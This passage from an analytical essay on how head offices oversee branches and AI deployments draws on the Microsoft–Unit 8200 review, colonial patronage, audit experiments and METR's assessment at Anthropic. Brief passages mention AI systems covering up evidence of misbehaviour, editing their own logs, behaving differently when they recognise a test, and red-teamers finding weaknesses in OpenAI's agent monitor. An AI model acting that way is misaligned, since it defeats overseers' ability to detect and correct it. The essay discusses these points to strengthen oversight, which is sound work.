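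The claim about what local staff knew is less well supported. One intelligence source told the reporters that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were given a clearer idea of the project's purpose than the documents gave. The source said that nobody was supposed to tell the executives exactly what the data was, but that they knew the unit had run out of server space and that the files were audio.

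Microsoft denied having known of any surveillance of civilians. Its spokesperson told +972 Magazine that the work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. After publication, the Israeli military said that Microsoft was not working, and had never worked, with it on storing or processing data.

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft chose and paid the investigators, an arrangement that can bias an inspection. On 25 September, 50 days after the articles appeared, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled a set of services for a unit within the ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. The review had so far found evidence, including information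 about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands, that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the military's statement in August.

Accounts of Microsoft's finding differ. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* relays a Guardian report that Microsoft told Israeli officials Unit 8200 had violated the company's terms of service. Brad Smith's message to employees did not say that the unit had violated them.

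One reason for the caution may be that the investigators never looked at the stored files. Because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, the investigators read only the company's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages. Brad Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not access under these promises.

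The privacy rule prevented headquarters from confirming the allegation itself, because business records can show how much storage a customer buys and in which country, but not whether the files are phone calls. However, Microsoft could have consulted those records at any time, so the rule does not explain why nobody at headquarters had asked sooner what an intelligence agency was keeping in thousands of terabytes of storage in the Netherlands.

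In early May 2026, Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, who had run Microsoft Israel for four years, would leave at the end of the month. According to Halverson's *Leader of Microsoft Israel to step down amid probe*, neither side gave a reason, except that Microsoft said he was taking a new path in technology and AI.

The Israeli press gave reasons for Haimovich's departure. On 11 May Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that a team from headquarters had arrived several weeks earlier to examine the subsidiary, particularly the sales department that dealt with the ministry. The team had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management had not been fully transparent about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department had also left. Globes attributes the claim that this had damaged trust at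 headquarters to an unnamed person in the software market who was familiar with the affair.

Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*, published the same day, says that the departure resulted directly from the review's findings. According to Ynet, the investigators were especially interested in how reliable the branch's reports to global management had been. It adds that headquarters apparently feared that other Israeli bodies were breaking Microsoft's terms and that the local office knew or chose not to look.

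Globes reported that headquarters then moved Microsoft Israel from its regional management in Dubai to Microsoft France until it found a successor, but company sources denied this to Ynet. In August, Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) named the successor, who had led Nvidia's Israeli operation for a decade.

Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, describes Haimovich as vital to the relationship with Unit 8200. But Haimovich's four years in the post began in 2022, and Nadella had met the unit's commander in late 2021. The relationship therefore predated Haimovich's tenure, regardless of what Haimovich did or did not report.

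The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, complained that the public had to guess how the departure and the investigation were linked. Just before the news broke, EFF and four other organisations, including Amnesty International, had asked Microsoft to publish its findings.

Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham 2026, *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel's use*, the Guardian). Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* states that the factual findings had not changed since September. The company had given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was consistent with the terms. The summary does not mention Haimovich or the other departures, and it does not repeat the press's accusation that people in Israel misled headquarters.

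Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said it had examined whether employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the military after the attack of 7 October 2023. They said it had also found that several people managing projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still its reservists. +972 Magazine had already reported in August 2025 that some of the engineers were former members.

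If the reports about local staff are right, they fit the incentive condition fairly well. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft estimated in internal documents from 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Globes reports that the company had appointed Haimovich, who was well known for selling to government, partly to win more public business after it lost Israel's main government cloud contract to Amazon and Google. Loyalty could have added to the financial incentive, because a reservist who believes that an archive saves lives has a reason to keep quiet that changes to bonuses would not remove.

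The chance of being caught was probably small, because headquarters did not look at customers' content, and employees who hold a foreign government's security clearance may not be free to tell their employer what they have seen.

*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people were the least forthcoming. That is plausible, though no published interview record confirms it. The two reviews also had different starting points, since the first dealt largely with harm to people in Gaza, while the second had a precise allegation about phone recordings and a country in which to look for them.

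Microsoft grouped its new measures into five areas:

- a stronger review of national-security work before it signs a contract;
- closer oversight of security clearances in some countries outside the United States;
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project grows or a conflict breaks out;
- clearer guidance for employees on acceptable uses and on when to escalate a question;
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including a reporting channel that accepts anonymous reports and that it had introduced the previous autumn.

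Most of these measures should raise p, and the guidance may help people who would otherwise break a rule by mistake. The summary mentions no change to sales targets or to how Microsoft pays its local managers, so b may be as large as before. The rule against opening customers' files in such an investigation also remains, so if another customer misuses its storage, headquarters may again have to learn of it from an employee or a newspaper.

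### When the centre has favourites

The leaked documents also suggest that Microsoft's headquarters may have had a conflict of interest. According to +972 Magazine, they show that Nadella called the partnership with Unit 8200 "critical" and that the company internally described it as "an incredibly powerful brand moment". Microsoft denies that its leadership was involved in the surveillance project. But a head office that profits from a fast-growing branch has reasons not to examine it too closely, and a branch that notices this may volunteer less information. Danske Bank had a similar conflict in 2014 over the sale price of its Baltic business.

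Enforcing the rules can also cost the centre money. Globes cites estimates that Israeli defence units have moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. It expects the defence ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale.

Some Microsoft shareholders want a check on headquarters itself. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a proposal that the company report on how well its human rights checks work won over 26 per cent support at the 2025 annual meeting. A similar proposal goes to a vote on 8 December 2026. The shareholders who filed it hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, up from $80 million the year before.

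There is little evidence on how much harm a conflict of interest at the centre does, but British Colonial Office records make it possible to measure the harm from one kind. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2017) uses data on all 456 governors who served in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966, excluding India, which a different ministry ran. Until 1930 the Secretary of State for the Colonies, a politician in London, appointed governors at his own discretion. Xu counts a governor as connected to the minister if the two shared ancestors, belonged to the same group, such as the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university.

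Xu compares the same governor under different ministers to separate the effect of his connections from that of his fixed abilities and background. Simply comparing connected governors with the rest would prove little, because well-connected men might have differed from the others in many ways. Ministers lasted about three years on average, while a governor's term in a colony was six, so an election or a cabinet reshuffle could give a governor a friend in London, or take one away, partway through his term.

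Before 1930, the same governor earned about 10 per cent more when he was connected to the minister. Each post had a fixed salary, so the increase came from promotion to better-paid colonies, which were also larger and closer to London. But he performed worse when connected. In the same colony, a governor raised 4 per cent less revenue a year when he was connected. He also granted more exemptions from trade taxes, and investment fell. Social unrest was reported more often under connected governors, who also received fewer public awards.

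Those figures show how a connection changed a governor's behaviour. Favouritism also affected which governor got which colony. Xu measured this by using the six-year rotation of governors to predict when a connected one would arrive for reasons unrelated to the colony. Each additional year under a connected appointee cut revenue growth over the appointment by 13 percentage points.

Xu accepts that, in theory, patronage could turn out well or badly. A minister may know things about an old friend that no selection board would discover, and a loyal friend may need less watching. But under the incentive condition, patronage could go wrong if the minister is more lenient with friends. If he punishes a stranger for every offence he learns of but a friend for only one in five, the friend's p is a fifth of the stranger's, and the penalty would have to be five times as large to deter the friend equally.

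The gaps in promotion and performance between connected and unconnected governors disappeared after 1930, when a civil service reform put an independent board in charge of appointing governors. The Depression began at about the same time, but it affected both groups alike, so it does not easily explain why the gaps closed. A more serious reservation is that revenue was London's measure of success. People in the colonies may not have minded a governor who collected less, though the reports of unrest do not suggest that they were happier.

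Xu also finds that a colony's tax revenue in 2010 was lower by 0.7 per cent of GDP for each extra year it had spent under connected governors before 1930. Years under connected governors after the reform had no such effect. This estimate compares at most 70 places across a century of wars, independence and changes of government, so it is less reliable than the comparisons of the same governor over time.

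An executive who chose the Lisbon manager, or who persuaded the insurer's board to buy the AI model, has some of the same reasons to be lenient when the news is bad. The insurer could copy the reform of 1930 by letting people with no stake in the result make appointments. Those people would still need a way to find out what the manager is doing. The Colonial Office's board changed who picked the governors, but a 1938 account that Xu quotes describes a minister who still relied mainly on the governor for information about the colony and would not lightly overrule his advice.

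## Checking a branch without relying on its own reports

A centre that oversees AI deployments depends less on local managers' reports than a colonial minister did, because AI systems leave electronic records and many of the systems run on computers the centre owns or rents. It can also sample decisions itself and send its own people to inspect the branch. Each of these methods misses something, and a branch can interfere with some of them.

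### What the centre can collect for itself

A *register* is a list of deployments that records where each one is, what it is for, which version of the model it uses and who is responsible for it. US federal agencies keep such inventories. If a model version is faulty, the insurer's head office can use its register to find every office that runs it. But a register does not show how people use a system, and an entry goes out of date as soon as someone in Lisbon edits the instructions. The register also leaves out any deployment that nobody declared, such as a chatbot that a manager pays for with a company card.

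Head office can estimate how many deployments are missing from the register by comparing it with a second list, such as invoices from AI suppliers. Suppose the register lists 120 deployments, the invoices cover 90, and 72 appear on both. The register then contains 80 per cent of the invoiced deployments. If it also contains 80 per cent of all deployments, the total is 150, of which 30 are unregistered. Of those 30, 18 are in the invoices and 12 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate of 150 is probably too low, because free chatbot accounts are likely to be missing from both lists.

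*Usage records* show each request to a system, usually with the time, the account, the model version and the answer. An automatic alert on Lisbon's daily refusals could have caught the faulty instruction within days, rather than the five weeks it took with monthly figures. The records can also suggest whether human review is real, since a clerk who approves sixty refusals in ten minutes has not read them. They do not show what staff did with an answer after copying it into another program.

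Usage records are independent evidence only if the branch, including any AI agent with access to its own logs, cannot alter them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants developers to protect the tools that record their systems' actions as carefully as any other critical security equipment.

Software can also summarise how people use a system without showing anyone their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool Anthropic built to do this. A model notes the topic of each conversation, the software groups similar conversations, and a model then describes each group without private details. The tool discards groups that come from too few people. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy. It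 also exposed a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although none of their conversations looked suspicious alone.

Leaving small groups out of a summary protects individuals but also hides rare problems. If only the Lisbon manager has told the claims model to refuse claims without photographs, the summary may omit those cases. These summaries are therefore better at finding misuse that is common across many branches than misuse confined to one branch.

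A sample of complete decisions restores the detail. A reviewer at head office can take a refused claim from Lisbon and decide it again without seeing the model's answer. If the two decisions differ, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree, because the reviewer has the same file as the model and cannot tell if a clerk left out the customer's photographs.

An inspector who visits Lisbon can open the post, talk to the clerks and telephone a few policyholders. Visits are expensive and brief, though, and staff who know the date can prepare. Visits are most useful for discovering what the records do not cover. In 2026 an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. They also found that when they began, OpenAI was not monitoring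 its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, and the monitor's alerts could not have revealed that gap.

### What blocks the view

Privacy promises can keep investigators from seeing the most useful evidence, as happened when Microsoft's investigators could not open the Israeli military's files. Several AI developers offer business customers a similar promise, to keep no copy of their prompts or the model's answers. An automatic filter can still check each request as it passes, but if a pattern emerges a month later, the developer cannot go back and read the text.

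Governments often keep classified work on networks with no internet connection, where a developer may be unable to see what its model does. Anthropic's Claude ran on such networks for the US military. In early 2026, the company and the Pentagon went to court after disagreeing over Anthropic's refusal to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told the court in March that once a contractor had installed Claude on an isolated government system, the company had no access to it and could not see what users typed. Anthropic had a reason to stress how little it could do, because it was arguing that it could not sabotage the military's systems. But if the statement is accurate, the company also had no direct way to check whether the military was respecting Anthropic's limits on Claude's use.

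OpenAI described a different arrangement when it reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. Its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI operated, and some of its employees with security clearance would stay involved. This should give OpenAI a better view than Anthropic had. But those employees may be unable to tell colleagues without clearance what they have seen, so the company as a whole could know much less than they do.

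A developer can also be unable to monitor its model on ordinary commercial networks. Many businesses use a model through a cloud provider, which runs it and keeps the records. Amazon has assured customers of Bedrock, its service for this, that the models' developers cannot see customers' prompts. With open-weight models, the developer may not even know that a deployment exists.

When head office cannot take records out of a branch's isolated system, it can sometimes test the system by sending the branch invented claims whose correct answers it knows. The results would show how the system handles those claims, provided the branch ran them on the live version with its usual instructions. Alternatively, an inspector with clearance could read real decisions inside the network and report only how many were wrong.

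### How many decisions to check

If a share q of a branch's decisions is faulty and a reviewer checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Each file is sound with probability 1 − q, so the chance that all k are sound is (1 − q)^k, and the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If 5 per cent of Lisbon's decisions are faulty, checking 59 files gives head office a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty decision. The number of files needed hardly depends on how many claims Lisbon handles, as long as it handles far more than 59.

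Rarer faults need larger samples. For the same 95 per cent chance, head office would need 299 files if one decision in a hundred were faulty, and 2,995 if it were one in a thousand. The number of files needed is roughly 3 divided by q, the fault rate. If all 59 files are sound, head office can conclude only that a fault rate of 5 per cent or more is unlikely, not that Lisbon makes no mistakes.

The 59 files also have to come from Lisbon. If Lisbon handles one-fortieth of the company's claims and every other office is faultless, a 5 per cent fault rate in Lisbon is 0.125 per cent across the company. A sample of 59 files from the whole company would then have only about a 7 per cent chance of including a faulty one. Checking 59 files from each of 40 offices means reading 2,360.

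Reviewers also miss faults. If they recognise only half the faulty files they read, q in the formula falls from 0.05 to 0.025, and reading 59 files gives a 78 per cent chance of finding a fault. Getting back to 95 per cent would take 119 files.

The formula assumes that every decision has the same chance of selection, so it fails if the branch chooses the files. If Lisbon chooses, the relevant q is the share of faults among the files it sends. A manager who knows which refusals were improper can make that share zero, and head office will then find no faults whether it reads 59 files or 5,900. An honest manager may also distort the sample by sending complete, tidy files because they seem easiest to review. Head office should therefore draw the sample itself, after the branch has made the decisions, from a log that the branch cannot edit.

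### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A centre that hires outside auditors for this checking also has to know whether they tell the truth. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules included safeguards, such as a limit of three consecutive years with the same auditor and loss of certification for false reports. But auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

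The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The fee was 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave the auditor a modest profit.

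The researchers also arranged *back-checks*, independent second measurements to test whether the auditors' readings were true. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places for a random 20 per cent of the readings. Half of these visits were within ten days of the audit. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. They paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

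Back-checks at the plants under the old system showed that auditors had often underreported pollution. The auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. The auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but the back-checks found only 19 per cent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

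The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, readings at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants. Almost all the improvement was in water pollution. Part of the gap comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

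The reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

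The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began at the start of the second year, which suggests those payments helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have helped much, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They also warn that over a longer period the staff who did the back-checks might have started colluding with the auditors.

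More checking by the regulator did not work as well. In a second part of the project, retired officials increased inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to about four. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report for the funding body 3ie, gives preliminary results. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

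### Village roads in Indonesia

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested audits more directly, on about 600 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken had officials tell a random group of villages that they were certain to be audited. The auditors later presented their findings at public village meetings.

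Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel the builders had used, and Olken's team surveyed local prices and wages. They used this information to estimate what each road had cost, then subtracted that from what the village claimed to have spent to find the missing money. It came to about 28 per cent of spending in villages that had not been promised an audit and about 19 per cent in villages that had.

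A 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit therefore cut the missing share by less than a third. Auditors often found procedural lapses that gave little ground for prosecution, so punishment was far from certain even when an audit was guaranteed. In terms of the incentive condition, the centre had raised the chance of noticing a breach much more than the chance of acting on it. Villages that expected an audit also gave more of the construction jobs to relatives of the people in charge, so some of the favouritism had shifted to a form that auditors were less likely to object to.

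Olken also tried supervision by villagers, inviting more of them to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and handing out anonymous comment forms. On average these measures had little effect. The forms did reduce the missing money when schools sent them home with pupils, bypassing the village leadership.

### Which results could carry over to AI audits

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor seems the most likely to carry over to AI, because the conflict of interest isn't specific to pollution. An auditor hired by the Lisbon branch has a reason to please that branch. Head office can hire the auditor itself, and a regulator could charge all AI companies a fee and assign auditors from a pool. The pool has to be large enough, though. In the experiment's first year, 42 firms audited the Gujarat plants. Many firms could re-examine home-insurance claims, but far fewer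 could judge a developer's most advanced model.

Back-checks need something that two people can measure and agree on. Two competent laboratories should get similar readings from the same drain, but two honest reviewers may disagree about a borderline insurance claim. Head office could first measure how often its own reviewers disagree. If they differ on 8 per cent of files and the outside auditor differs from them on 9 per cent, there is no reason for suspicion, but if the auditor differs on 30 per cent, that would need an explanation.

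AI is easier to back-check than a factory in one respect, because head office can keep a copy of the model, its instructions and the claim, and run them again months later. A plant's emissions can change in the days between two visits. Head office should still expect some variation, because many models do not give the same answer every time. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, so the second check should use real decisions where possible.

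The effect on pollution may be harder to reproduce than the effect on reporting. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity and sometimes did, so dirty plants had good reason to clean up once auditors reported honestly. An accurate report about Lisbon won't fix the problem there unless head office acts on it.

The Indonesian result about relatives shows the risk of narrow audits. If auditors examine only refusals, a Lisbon manager can save money by leaving difficult claims undecided. Sampling open claims as well as closed ones would make that harder.

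Neither experiment involved AI, and both worked by changing what people expected to gain or lose. Such incentives may not work on an AI model doing the auditing, but back-checks can still show how often it is wrong.

### Inspectors who stay on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two to a site. These *resident inspectors* can enter the control room unannounced, attend meetings and read the plant's fault records. The commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, but, as with Gujarat's central pool, a plant cannot choose its inspectors or withhold their pay.

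An inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to see the plant as they do, so the commission limits postings to seven years. Moving inspectors more often would better protect their independence but waste more of their knowledge. If it takes a year to learn a plant, an inspector spends one-seventh of a seven-year posting learning, and half of a two-year one. With two inspectors at a site, the commission can replace them at different times, so one always knows the plant.

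Inspectors stationed at a site can still fail to understand what they see. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had built up over years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant. The commission's own review found that its staff had known of several symptoms, including acid deposits and clogged filters, but had not connected them.

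Two proposals in late 2026 would have put evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that these principles include independent evaluators with "employee-like access". The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would use government evaluators instead. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

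Any such law would have to specify who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, how long they stay and what they may publish. It would also need to provide other ways to supervise deployers. An evaluator at a developer's headquarters can watch how the developer trains and tests a model and how its staff use it, but will see little of what happens at an insurer in Lisbon, and even less on a classified network.

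### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a small trial of inside access, with Anthropic in the position of a branch, although METR could not give it orders. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work involved about two and a half full-time people and about fifteen interviews.

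METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

An outsider could not have made the same estimate, because some of the evidence came from unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for the acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included the newer models.

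Inside access also helped METR decide which of the company's own evidence to discount. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The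 public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would probably have assumed a smaller number. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The public cannot check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose these removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but must trust METR about the missing evidence.

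Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on grounds of both commercial sensitivity and safety. That argument is reasonable, but a company hiding something embarrassing could also make it.

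Other reviews have needed far less redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The review examined whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes, which may involve fewer trade secrets than the causes of faster progress.

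METR avoids part of the problem that corrupted Gujarat's audits, because it takes no payment from the companies it assesses. They do give it access and tokens (units of model use), and it can do this work only if they let it in. Anthropic invited METR, much as a Gujarat factory chose its auditor. The relationship has survived some criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, but three months later METR's staff were working at the company.

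A government agency or a second evaluator could read the full evidence in confidence and state publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. This would be a check on both METR and Anthropic, and would reveal little that competitors could use.

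## Who decides what, and how the centre stops a deployment

The person who acts on an audit's findings might be the Lisbon manager, who can delete a faulty instruction in a minute, or an executive at head office, who may need a committee's approval first.

The Lisbon manager knows that local builders doubled their prices in the spring, while head office knows that eleven other offices want the same exception to the payment limits and that the company can't afford to grant it to all of them. Sending every decision to head office delays claims and leaves them to people with no experience of Portuguese repair costs. But a Lisbon manager who makes every decision has little reason to consider the effects on the rest of the company, such as a regulator's inquiry into the whole company over one office's refusals.

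### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A person who has the right to decide but lacks the information to use it has formal authority without real authority. For example, a head of claims who can overrule Lisbon but knows nothing about a case will usually accept Lisbon's recommendation, as long as the two want roughly the same thing.

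In their model, head office learns which option is best with probability E, and the branch learns it with probability e. Head office has the formal authority, so it makes the decision whenever it is informed. The branch has real authority when it is informed and head office is not, which happens with probability

(1 − E) × e

If head office knows enough to judge one case in five, and the Lisbon branch knows enough to judge nine in ten, Lisbon in effect decides 72 per cent of cases, the ones it can judge and head office cannot. If head office hires analysts and can then judge three cases in five, Lisbon's share drops to 36 per cent. It may drop further, because staff who expect head office to overrule them have less reason to investigate, so closer supervision may leave the branch less informed.

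An AI system can acquire real authority in the same way. A clerk who approves a model's refusals without reading them has handed the decision to the model. Overruling a model probably doesn't discourage it, so the loss of initiative is mainly a problem when supervising people.

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) models a company with two divisions whose decisions have to fit together. Each division's manager knows local conditions that nobody else can observe. Either both managers report to headquarters, which decides for them, or they talk to each other and decide for themselves. In the model, the managers do better on their own if their interests are closely enough aligned, however much coordination matters.

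This is because managers distort what they tell headquarters. Each exaggerates local conditions to pull the common decision their way, and they exaggerate more when headquarters cares more about uniformity. Managers who decide for themselves become franker with each other as coordination matters more, because both lose if they fail to agree. But if each cares mostly about their own division, headquarters should decide once coordination matters enough. So the insurer's offices could probably agree among themselves on the wording of refusal letters if their bonuses depended on the whole company's results, but head office would have to choose the wording if bonuses depended on local results. Agreement is presumably also harder among forty offices than between the model's two divisions.

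### Moving authority in Punjab

In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when authority moves from monitors to the people they monitor. In Punjab, Pakistan, each government office has a procurement officer who buys its supplies. Before a supplier gets paid, a separate agency, the Accountant General's office, must approve the paperwork. Its power over the officers comes mainly from the delay it can cause by demanding more documents. Officers were much more likely to describe incomplete paperwork as a severe threat to their careers than overpaying.

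The researchers randomly divided about 600 officers in 26 districts into four groups. One group received more autonomy. Its officers could spend about $1,000 in cash, roughly a tenth of an average budget, without prior approval, and monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list. Officers in another group competed for bonuses of between half a month's and two months' salary for getting good value. A third group had both the autonomy and the bonuses, and the last had neither. All the officers recorded their purchases in detail, so the researchers could compare what different offices paid for the same kind of pen or printing paper.

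Officers with more autonomy paid about 9 per cent less, and the goods they bought were no worse. Officers given only bonuses paid 3 per cent less, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The effects behind these averages depended heavily on how slow the monitors were. Bandiera and colleagues judged the slowness of a district's monitors by the share of purchases they approved in June, the last month of the financial year, when offices were about to lose any unspent money. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20 per cent under the slowest monitors and had no effect where the June share was below 22 per cent. Bonuses, by contrast, cut prices by 6 per cent under prompt monitors and had no effect where monitors left more than 48 per cent of approvals until June. An officer who can't get suppliers paid on time has little control over what they charge, so a bonus for low prices achieves little.

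Faster payment cannot fully explain the savings. The cash covered only a small part of each budget, and the researchers calculated that ending a six-month wait for payment would account for the lower prices only if suppliers had been charging 242 per cent annual interest. Their model suggests another reason, which is that a monitor helps only if it serves the public interest better than the officer does. If both are equally self-interested, adding the monitor makes things worse, because each may take a cut. A centre should therefore ask whether its reviewers are any better than the staff or systems they will review.

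Bandiera and colleagues had not planned the comparison between fast and slow monitors and could not assign monitors to districts at random, so other differences between the districts may explain part of the pattern. The overall 9 per cent figure is more reliable.

The experiment is weak evidence about rare, severe harms, because the officers were buying stationery and cleaning products, and a bad purchase wasted only a little money. If one purchase in 100,000 had been catastrophic, the sample of about 21,000 would have had only a one-in-five chance of including one. Auditors could also still check the cash spending after the end of the year, which is soon enough to deal with overpriced pens but too late to prevent a death. The case for autonomy is therefore strongest for frequent decisions that the centre can correct later, such as how much Lisbon pays for a broken window.

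### When every branch asks at once

Even honest and competent monitors become slow when too many requests reach them at once. A company might have 200 branches that each ask the centre for a decision once every two hours on average, or 100 requests an hour in total. Twelve reviewers who each handle ten requests an hour can keep up, because their combined capacity is 120. If a storm then raises the rate to 5 requests an hour per branch, the centre receives 1,000 an hour but still handles only 120, so the backlog grows by 880 an hour.

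After two hours, 1,760 requests are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost 15 hours for an answer. When the storm passes, the reviewers can clear only 20 more requests an hour than they receive, so the backlog lasts another 88 hours. With twice as many reviewers, the backlog would still grow by 760 requests an hour during the storm. The company would need 100 reviewers to keep up, and 90 of them would have nothing to do on a normal day.

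Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had a similar problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Here each car is like a branch, and the remote staff are the centre. The cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and slow answers added to the congestion.

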